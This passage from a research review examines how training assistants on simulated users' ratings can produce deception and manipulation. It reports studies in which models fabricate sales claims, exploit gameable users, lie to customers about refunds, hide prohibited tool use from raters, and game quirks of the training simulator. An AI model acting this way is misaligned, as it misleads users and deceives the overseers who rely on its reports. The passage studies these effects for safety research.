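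The instructions told the models to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, then compared each message with its source to look for problems. The results for the text-feedback version were as follows, where a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model:

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
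| Sales, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. Some fabrications were small. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and a post about a bombing changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

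El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about 40%, or roughly four more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two numbers come from different versions of the Llama model.

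The link between success and deception is also weaker than the title suggests. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches increased even though the pitches hardly became more popular, and Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, the models again became more persuasive, and populism and misrepresentation in sales again rose. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The makeup of the simulated audience evidently affects which harmful behaviors a model learns.

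The simulated audience sees only the messages, not the product description or the news story, so an invented detail costs the model nothing. El and Zou note that real people could draw on what they know and punish fabrication. (People did prefer one trained model's product descriptions, a result that belongs with the other tests on people.)

*Moloch's Bargain* optimises messages rather than conversations. The audience reads two texts and makes one choice, so there is no later turn in which earlier influence could be rewarded. The experiment supports the general point that optimising for approval can produce dishonesty as a side effect, but it provides no evidence on whether a longer horizon makes this worse.

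### Replications with a stronger training method

Williams and colleagues expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. The closest replication, by Eshuijs and colleagues, had more mixed results. They trained 11 models with GRPO in single-reply experiments based on therapy talk, action advice and political questions, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users.

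Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). The difference between therapy talk and action advice is odd, because in both a user considers doing something harmful and asks a chatbot about it.

To find the cause, the researchers changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to that of therapy talk only after they also explicitly described the user as vulnerable and removed differences in how the two kinds of users wrote. Larger models seem better at noticing an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, and they respond with more care. But they also seem better at noticing from someone's tone that the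 person wants approval, and at exploiting that.

Real users rarely say they are easily influenced, so the second case seems closer to ordinary use. That makes the results for action advice more worrying than those for therapy talk, which were reassuring. But the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

The choice of algorithm also affects whether training finds manipulation. GRPO compared only five replies to the same user, while KTO drew on a pool of 160 conversations, so each GRPO update had fewer chances to reinforce a rare harmful reply. A newer algorithm is therefore not always better at finding manipulation, at least when the starting model rarely produces it.

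Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether standard safety tests could predict which models would become harmful, and most could not. One exception was a sycophancy test taken before training, which was a good predictor in action advice but not in therapy talk. In action advice, the more sycophantic models later exploited users more (sycophancy had a correlation of −0.87 with the safety score). This complements the earlier finding that such tests often miss the harm after training.

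*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports a result similar to the booking one, in AI agents whose raters see only part of what the agents do. Reinforcement learning for task success drove the rate of deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, which included online shopping and answering questions by searching. In the search task, some agents used prohibited tools and hid this from the rater. Even a careful rater can't object to tool use they don't see.

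### Longer conversations

Experiments with longer conversations are fewer and less consistent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) placed models in customer service conversations of up to ten turns. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question to confirm that it knows what the customer is owed, so ignorance can't explain a later denial. The model then receives private instructions that describe the company's business goals but never mention lying.

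Under these instructions, the 18 models lied in about 25% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases. Business pressure in the instructions produced these rates without any further training.

Further training on rewards that favoured the company did not significantly raise the rate of lying. This is the clearest negative result so far and counts against the idea that any reward for a bad outcome will quickly produce more lies. But the training runs were small and covered only a few models, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Training on examples selected for how well they deceived did not make lies under business pressure more frequent either. It did make lies more successful in conversations where the model had no business reason to lie, a change that a developer would miss by only counting lies.

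The simulated customers also differed in how much they trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to distrustful customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. Yet the models lied equally often to both, at about 38%, so they were not targeting the customers who were easiest to fool. This suggests that the targeting in the experiments of Williams and colleagues came from training and is not something language models do by default. The comparison isn't exact, because these models had to work out from the conversation how trusting a customer was.

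*EvoEmo* (2025) comes closer to showing what additional turns can add. It optimised agents that sell goods in multi-turn price negotiations, and manipulative tactics emerged. A seller might claim early on that demand is high, then cite this later to justify refusing a lower price. An agent that makes only one offer can't prepare a lie in this way. But bargaining is inherently adversarial, so the result is less informative about an assistant that is supposed to be on the user's side.

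The training methods that Williams and colleagues lacked in 2024 now exist. Phan and colleagues apply GRPO to complete conversations, treating the simulated user's messages as context and updating the assistant only on its own replies. Naous and colleagues have shown that a simulated user's ratings can serve as the reward. By combining the two methods, researchers could run the action-advice experiment over ten turns with a better optimiser.

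Both groups used their methods to make assistants more useful. None of the experiments above showed that an assistant trained on users' ratings over many turns manipulates users more than the same assistant trained on single replies. The prediction that longer horizons will produce more manipulation therefore still rests mainly on the theory and on the two-turn results from the experiments with action advice and with users who had identical openings.

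## How simulated users differ from people in being influenced

In the flattery example, flattery increases the assistant's reward only because the user rates later replies more generously. If a simulated user reacts this way but real people barely do, an assistant trained on that simulator has learned a habit that does little to raise real people's ratings. If people react more strongly than the simulator does, the incentive to flatter is stronger with them than it was in training. Several research groups, most of them in 2026, have compared how simulated users and people react.

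### Matching behaviour and matching reactions

The usual way to check a simulator is to compare how often it does something, such as complaining, with how often people do it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) calls a match in this frequency level fidelity. Effect fidelity means matching how much the frequency changes when the assistant behaves differently. Suppose people complain after 10% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and half of an assistant's answers are bad. A simulator that complains after 20% of answers, whatever their quality, matches people's overall complaint rate, but training the assistant to avoid its complaints would not favor good answers over bad ones.

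A constant error in a simulated user's ratings can do almost no harm to reinforcement learning. If the user rates every reply 0.1 too high, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's average. An error in how different replies affect the ratings remains, because the algorithm learns from the differences between conversations.

Predicting people's answers accurately doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of how much an intervention changes them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from a climate psychology experiment that tested 11 interventions, such as a message about the scientific consensus, on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Li and Ji gave three small language models each participant's profile and asked for that person's answers. On a 100-point scale, the models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about the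 same as those of simple statistical models (23 to 24). But the language models' estimates of how much the interventions changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the statistical models. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a correlation of only 0.10.

Making the simulated answers more realistic could make the estimated effects worse. When Li and Ji included similar real respondents' answers in the instructions, the individual simulated answers improved, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models also linked beliefs to actions too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among people, 0.39 among simulated people with basic instructions, and 0.75 when the instructions told the model to reason from a psychological theory. A developer who relied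 on such a simulator would overestimate how often a changed belief leads to a changed decision. These were survey answers, though, and a conversation gives a simulator more to react to.

A direct test is to compare how people and simulators respond to a good assistant and a bad one. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google collected the human half of this comparison, 4,146 conversations about shopping for clothes. Each participant had four shopping tasks and was randomly assigned an assistant for each, either a helpful one (about 80% of the time) or one instructed to be tangential and confusing, so the same person could meet both. Reported frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23. Simulators that drew on real conversations adapted to an unfamiliar assistant more realistically than one that had only written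 instructions, although none fully matched people.

In the same study, a language model rated the human conversations and correctly detected the difference between the two assistants, but exaggerated its size. A language model judge can therefore make a reaction look stronger than it was.

### Politeness and cooperation

The best-documented difference is that simulated users are too polite and too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. People used polite words in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o, and 29.0% of their messages were short, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. People also made more accusations, while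 simulators tended to give all the necessary details at once. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours with word lists and text patterns, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. But they counted them over whole conversations, so a low rate of accusations doesn't show whether a simulated customer would react more mildly than a person to the same mistake, which is what matters for influence.

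Their comparison of ratings bears more directly on that question. After the conversations, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in politeness on the shopping tasks, with polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's. Compared with the agent's success with participants in the United States, its success in simulation was too low on some tasks and too high on others. With these participants, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Some of this is probably chance, because the tasks were sorted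 by only five simulated attempts, and a task that fails five times may succeed on the sixth. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English.

Evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning a simulator on real users' messages makes it behave more like them. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how users behaved in thousands of WildChat conversations and in simulated versions of them. They then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On their main measure, where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users differed by 0.03 or less. The lowest scores among 24 simulators were 0.25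 on coding and 0.41 on writing. UserLM-8b, a small fine-tuned simulator, did best on writing, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Another fine-tuned model, HumanLM-opinion, almost tied for first on coding.

Yet these two models were among the least realistic in the customer service test. HumanLM-opinion scored 46.9 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' overall index, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had trouble following the complicated instructions for each customer. A simulator's realism therefore depends on the task as well as on how the developer built it. Mehri and colleagues also found that combining two simulators with complementary habits gave a more realistic mix of users than either alone.

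Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people learned mathematics or wrote documents with an assistant. When they gave the simulator a detailed profile of each user, ratings based on the simulated conversations agreed better with people's ratings of the same assistants, with the rank correlation rising from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These correlations are high enough to be useful for comparing assistants. But GPT-4o had written each profile from the conversation that the simulator was about to re-enact, and a developer wouldn't have that information about a new user.

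### Customers who keep considering the offer

People who lose interest in a sales conversation often stop replying. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. For 374 of the conversations, Chen had Claude write the customer's next message at several points, given the conversation up to that point. A language model then sorted the real and simulated messages into stages, from resisting the offer to deciding to buy.

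Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance and 21.9% came from someone considering the offer, compared with 13.5% and 40.1% of the simulated messages at the same points. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The share of messages from customers about to buy was 4.3% in both cases, so the simulation didn't produce extra sales.

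The simulated customers also overreacted to sales pitches. After a pitch, 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones came from someone considering the offer. After a neutral question, the shares were close, at 3.5% and 4.7%. This error in the pitch's effect is some of the clearest evidence that a simulated user can be too easy to influence.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The average error almost disappeared, but simulated non-buyers still seemed slightly too interested, and simulated buyers now seemed too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but could not distinguish which customers should lose interest.

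I think this conclusion is too strong, because a perfect simulator would show the same pattern.

Suppose that after the same conversation, half of the customers write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A perfect simulator would write "busy" half the time. It would seem too interested compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers, because it can't know which customer it is replacing. The comparison that shows an overreaction to pitches doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't sort customers by what they did later. But Chen reports the overreaction only for the simulator without the extra instruction, so the instruction might have corrected much of it.

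Language models also sorted the messages, and no person checked the labels. A model from a different company found a slightly larger difference between buyers and non-buyers, so the difference is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.

### Disagreeing with the assistant

Users who object when the assistant is wrong are harder to influence in some ways. To test whether simulated users object at the right moments, Huang took 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Simulators wrote the next user message from the same history, and a language model classified whether each message pushed back. A message counted as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had written, or insisted on the user's own position.

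| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

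Luna, the simulator that Huang studied most closely, pushed back just as often when the assistant agreed with the user as when it disagreed. The Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, reacted to disagreement roughly as people did, but pushed back far more often than people overall. They therefore had better effect fidelity than Luna but worse level fidelity. They wrote messages for only 200 of the conversations, so their results are less certain.

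Luna's replies depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a language model judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, to an outside observer, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

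When an assistant endorses a user's mistaken belief, the simulator, Luna, responds with annoyance much more often than the person it is supposed to represent would. A developer who trained an assistant with Luna could therefore easily underestimate how well such agreement works on real users.

Showing Luna how real users had responded to similar replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to that of people, but the rate was still about the same after challenges (24.0%) as after endorsements (23.5%). Instructing Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown restored most of the missing difference between the two rates, mainly because Luna corrected fewer of its own character's mistakes. It still disputed challenges that it considered wrong.

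The simulators could also end the conversation by not replying, but rarely did. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge, while Luna did so slightly more often after an endorsement.

Luna's lack of reaction depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, about a fifth of its messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request, with phrases such as "I meant". Huang didn't count these as pushback, but in about half of those that a language model checked, the user was really insisting. Counting half of them would reduce the gap between Luna's reaction and people's from 12 points to about 5, and counting all of them would remove it. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also found almost no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. The finding that Luna checks facts more than people do is more robust, since it held under every way of counting that Huang tried.

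### How beliefs change during a conversation

For rewards based on belief, the most relevant comparison is between people's beliefs and simulated users' beliefs after each message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes PersuasionTrace, a system for collecting these measurements. A participant rates their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argues the opposite side, and the participant rates the claim again after every message.

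The researchers sorted 84 conversations with people into two groups. In the first group of 44, people's views barely moved, ending on average 0.04 closer to the persuader's side on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 40, their views moved a lot early on and then partly back, ending 0.44 closer. People may vary along a continuum rather than fall into two distinct kinds, because the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and it grouped these conversations largely by the total amount of movement.

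Because the change in belief partly reverses, a reward that adds up the user's belief after every turn also gives the assistant credit for the temporary part. A simulated user whose belief shifts early and doesn't shift back would make early pressure look more effective than it is on these people.

An ordinary role-playing simulator decides how far its belief has moved in the same step as it reads the argument. The researchers built an alternative around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs connected by probabilities. Each of 27 claims has its own network, with three or four related beliefs on average. After each message from the persuader, the simulator goes through three steps:

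1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each one, it records which beliefs the argument concerns, which way it pushes them, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A formula moves the probabilities of those beliefs a little. The movement is larger if the argument is relevant and of a kind that this simulated person responds to.
3. A language model writes the reply, using the updated beliefs.

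Suppose the simulated person gives a probability of 0.4 that short videos reduce attention. The person gives the claim that social media make people stupid a probability of 0.7 if short videos do reduce attention, and 0.2 if they don't. The probability of the claim is then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. An argument that raises the probability that short videos reduce attention to 0.6 raises the probability of the claim to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. The language model still assesses each argument, but it can't switch opinions simply because the persuader told it to.

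GPT-5.4 rated how human the participants' behaviour looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0, the Bayesian-network simulator 81.3 and an ordinary role-playing simulator 64.7. Giving the ordinary simulator a description of the belief network didn't help (64.2), so the improvement seems to come from the separate updating step. But these scores are a language model's judgement of what looks human, and because the Bayesian-network simulator scored slightly higher than real people, the scale can't separate the best simulators from people.

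The two simulators differed much less in a more demanding test. The researchers gave each simulator one participant's initial beliefs, then compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started with similar ones. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian-network simulator and 0.145 for the ordinary one. This test used only one claim, and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

The ordinary simulator also changed its beliefs in response to a naive persuader, which made no arguments and only repeated in every turn that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, the naive persuader moved the ordinary simulator 0.076 further than GPT-5's arguments did, but it moved the Bayesian-network simulator 0.069 less than they did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the ordinary simulator's belief by 0.003 and the naive persuader moved it by 0.89, from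 the same starting point. This fits the belief coercion that Wei and colleagues saw in their trained prosecutors, which sometimes just pressed the juror to change its number.

However, no people talked to the naive persuader. Bare repetition seems very unlikely to move people more than GPT-5's arguments would, but we don't know how much it would move them, or whether the Bayesian-network simulator responds to it by the right amount.

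A simulator that gives in to repetition can still be impossible to persuade in other cases. The researchers had GPT-5 argue for the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, and then against it, starting the simulator from the opposite opinion each time. The version with the belief network in its instructions moved 0.92 towards the claim but did not move away from it. Across all claims, the average difference between how far the simulator moved in the two directions was 0.236 for this version, 0.154 for the ordinary simulator and 0.077 for the Bayesian-network one.

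### Too gullible or too stubborn

Comparisons with recorded changes of mind don't show that simulated users are generally too gullible, although results with sales pitches and bare assertions suggest that they are. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their view. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models then played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. The posters' own marks provided the correct answers, so this comparison didn't need a language model as judge.

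The models agreed poorly with the posters. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because a single post reveals little about its author.

The direction of the errors depended on the model. By design, half of the replies had changed the poster's view. About 80% of the replies persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only about a third persuaded GLM-4.7. Three of the eight models were too resistant, four were too receptive, and one made both kinds of error about equally often.

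The instructions mattered just as much. All eight models became more resistant when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini accepted about 80% of the replies when playing the poster, but as an observer it predicted a change of view for about 20% of them. A developer could therefore make the same model seem easy or hard to persuade by rewording its task.

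The models also responded to different kinds of replies than people did. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed the view of 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of the simulated ones, although such replies were rare. Appeals to experience or authority had more influence on models than on people. People were more likely to change their view when a reply introduced new material, while models responded more to replies that stayed close to the original post.

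*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found that in longer conversations, some language models underestimated how much people's beliefs changed and others overestimated it. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, on subjects such as investing or loneliness, and rated a related belief statement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. Four language models then read the conversations and predicted the final ratings. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o underestimated the change toward the statement by 1.3 points on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it by 2.1 and Llama 3.1 by 2.8, while DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no clear bias.

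These average biases are small, but GPT-4o's predictions for individual people were off by 14.3 points on average. People's beliefs changed by almost 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everybody would have been only slightly less accurate. Adding each person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently improve the predictions. The models in this study predicted a user's reaction without playing the user, and the results from ChangeMyView suggest that role-playing would have made the models more receptive.

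Shen and colleagues also applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the same conversations. Nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs had changed. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change.

A developer therefore can't correct a simulator just by making every simulated user harder to persuade. That might help with sales pitches and unsupported claims, but it would make a model that already underreacts to emotional appeals even less like real people.

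## What happens when training exploits the simulator

While an assistant trains, its developer mostly watches the average reward. When the reward rises, the assistant has learned something that scores well in conversations with its simulated user. The reward doesn't show what the assistant learned, and simulated users differ from people in enough ways that the learned behavior could be useless or harmful outside the simulation.

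### Three explanations for a rising reward

Suppose an assistant trains on conversations about business plans, with the simulated user's ratings as the reward, and the average rating goes up. The assistant may be giving better help. It may instead be influencing the user in a way that would also work on people, such as using flattery to get more generous ratings. Or it may have found a quirk of this particular simulator, such as a phrase after which it nearly always gives full marks. Simulator hacking means raising the reward through such a quirk, which other simulators and people don't share.

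The explanations predict different results in three tests:

| Why the reward rose | Ratings from other simulators | Quality of the finished plans, scored from outside | Ratings from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better help | Rise | Rises | Rise |
| Influence that works on people | Probably rise | Doesn't rise | Rise |
| Quirk of the training simulator | Don't rise | Doesn't rise | Don't rise |

Scoring by someone outside the conversation separates help from influence. For example, the assistant has no chance to flatter an accountant who reads only the finished plans. Ratings from people who talked with the assistant can't separate the two, because flattered people also give high ratings.

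A developer needs to test a model with people to tell whether it has learned to influence users or to exploit a quirk of the simulator. Testing with other simulators costs less, but they are also language models and may share the quirk. The belief coercion that the trained prosecutors learned may exploit such a shared quirk.

Help and a simulator quirk are the easiest two causes to tell apart, because any of the three tests should distinguish them. In practice, all three causes can contribute to a rise in reward at once, so it is useful to measure how much of the gain remains under each test.

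### How gullible the user has to be

The flattery example has so far assumed that flattery always works. Let p be the probability that it elates the user, which is a simple measure of gullibility. Otherwise the user stays sober and rates the later turns 0.6, as they would after a candid opening. Over three turns, the expected return from flattery is

0.5 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.3p) = 1.7 + 0.6p,

and the return from candour is still 1.8. Flattery therefore pays when p is greater than 1/6.

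Suppose the simulated user has p = 0.5 and real people have p = 0.1. In training, flattery returns 2.0, so the best policy flatters. With real people it returns 1.76, slightly less than candour. The assistant has learned a habit that makes its users a little less satisfied, and a large enough study with people would show this.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If the simulated user has p = 0.1 and people have p = 0.5, training favours candour and looks safe. The candid assistant is fine to release, but real users would give flattery a reward of 2.0, so the incentive appears as soon as the developer starts training on their ratings. Testing the candid assistant on people wouldn't reveal this incentive, because that assistant never flatters. To detect it, someone would have to deliberately give people a flattering assistant and compare the ratings.

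Even a simulator that is exactly as gullible as real people can give misleading results if its conversations are too short. Over H turns, flattery earns more reward than not flattering when p is greater than 1/(3(H − 1)). This threshold is 1/3 for two turns, 1/6 for three and 1/12 for five. If p = 0.1 for real people, flattery earns less over three turns but slightly more over five (3.02 versus 3.00).

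Matching people's average gullibility isn't enough either. Suppose every simulated user has p = 0.1, while one real person in ten always falls for flattery and the other nine never do. The average is the same, and flattering everybody returns 1.76 in both cases. But if the assistant can recognise the one in ten, it can flatter only that person, gain 0.5 with them, and raise its average to 1.85. The simulator has no such person, so training on it can't reveal this opportunity.

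### A predictable simulated user

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like simulator hacking by an AI agent that handles service requests by changing records in a database. The reward comes from comparing the database with the correct final version, so the simulated customer's opinion doesn't affect it. But the simulator determines what the customer reveals and when, and the agent may find ways of asking that draw out extra hints or convenient answers.

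They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The runs differed in the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks words. One run used 0.1, which makes the customer very predictable, and the other used 1.0.

In training, the agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, an extended version of the customer service test τ-bench. The agent with the predictable customer kept its high scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's scores rose and then fell, and on the shopping tasks they dropped sharply after a peak at around 600 to 700 training steps. The agent with the more varied customer had scores that held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and it eventually overtook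 the other agent.

A small calculation shows how a low temperature could have this effect. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, a certain question gets the customer to volunteer a useful detail 60% of the time, and that this depends on the choice of a single word. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, to the tenth power and rescales them to add up to one, so the 60% becomes 98%. Training can then exploit a phrasing that would work only slightly more often than not at a temperature of 1.0.

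The scores don't prove that the agent was steering the customer. It may have learned only one narrow way of talking and done worse with a customer who talked differently. In either case, much of what it learned was useful only with the simulator it trained on.

Even a database check, which is about as objective as a score can be, didn't prevent the problem, because the simulated customer supplied part of what the agent needed to succeed. For tasks like these, a developer has to change the simulated user as well as score the result from outside. Zeng and colleagues didn't change the user for their main result, a rise from 40.7% to 79.5% on τ²-Bench, where DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. They did train that agent at the higher temperature, which is reassuring.

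### Changing only the simulated user

If quirks of the simulator can inflate the reward, a more realistic simulator should produce an assistant that does better with people. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different simulated users. Everything else stayed the same, including the judges, their instructions and the algorithm. They built all the simulators in the main comparison from the same model with 14 billion parameters:

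- a role-playing simulator that writes every user message, including the first;
- the same simulator with a real WildChat user's first message;
- the same again, with a randomly chosen persona, such as someone impatient or someone who makes many typing errors;
- a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, which also starts from a real first message.

In the study with people, 283 participants each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement for at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply. The win rates, with ties counting as half a win, were:

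| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned vs role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in simulated conversations from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people liked it no better than the untrained model. They often found the trained assistant's responses thorough and polished but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and aware of context, although it lost when they wanted something short.

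However, the participants met only the simplest role-playing simulator's assistant. We don't know whether they would have noticed an improvement after training with real first messages or personas. Suh and colleagues compared all the versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from training. The assistant writes one reply in each, and three language models that had no part in the training check it against a list of requirements:

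| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real first message and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned, real first message | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator beats the simplest role-playing one by 7.9 points. About 3 of these points came from real first messages, which need no fine-tuning, and another point from personas. That leaves roughly half for the fine-tuned simulator's later messages. WildBench somewhat favours this simulator because both draw on conversations from the same collection of users, but the study with people doesn't have that problem.

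The advantage was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). It was not significant in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer depends less on understanding the user. All the participants were writing, so a study that included other tasks might have found a smaller preference.

With the fine-tuned simulator, the reward most likely rose because the assistant gave better help, since the gain held up in all three tests: with people, on an outside checklist and, as the next comparison shows, with other simulators. Influence may still have affected the people's choices, because they may prefer a reply that "feels more personal" for its warmth, whether or not the resulting text is any better.

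But the experiment provides little evidence about the incentive to influence users, because external judges supplied the whole reward and the simulated user never rated anything. Suh and colleagues tested whether realistic reactions teach an assistant to be more helpful, not what it learns when it is rewarded for pleasing the user. A realistic simulator should bring p closer to its value for people. If people are more gullible than the role-playing simulator, flattery would then earn more reward.

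### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't met in training. One was a second fine-tuned simulator that they kept for testing and had trained on later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The judges' average scores, out of 100, include these:

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing and personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
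|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All the trained assistants look about equally good when tested with the role-playing simulator, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would see no reason to use a better one. With the fine-tuned simulators, however, the assistant trained on simple role-playing trails by almost 10 points.

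Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with a role-playing user that started from real first messages. The gap between them stayed roughly flat in conversations with the role-playing user, but widened in longer conversations with the fine-tuned simulator. The role-playing user's cooperative follow-up messages hadn't prepared the assistant trained on them for harder ones.

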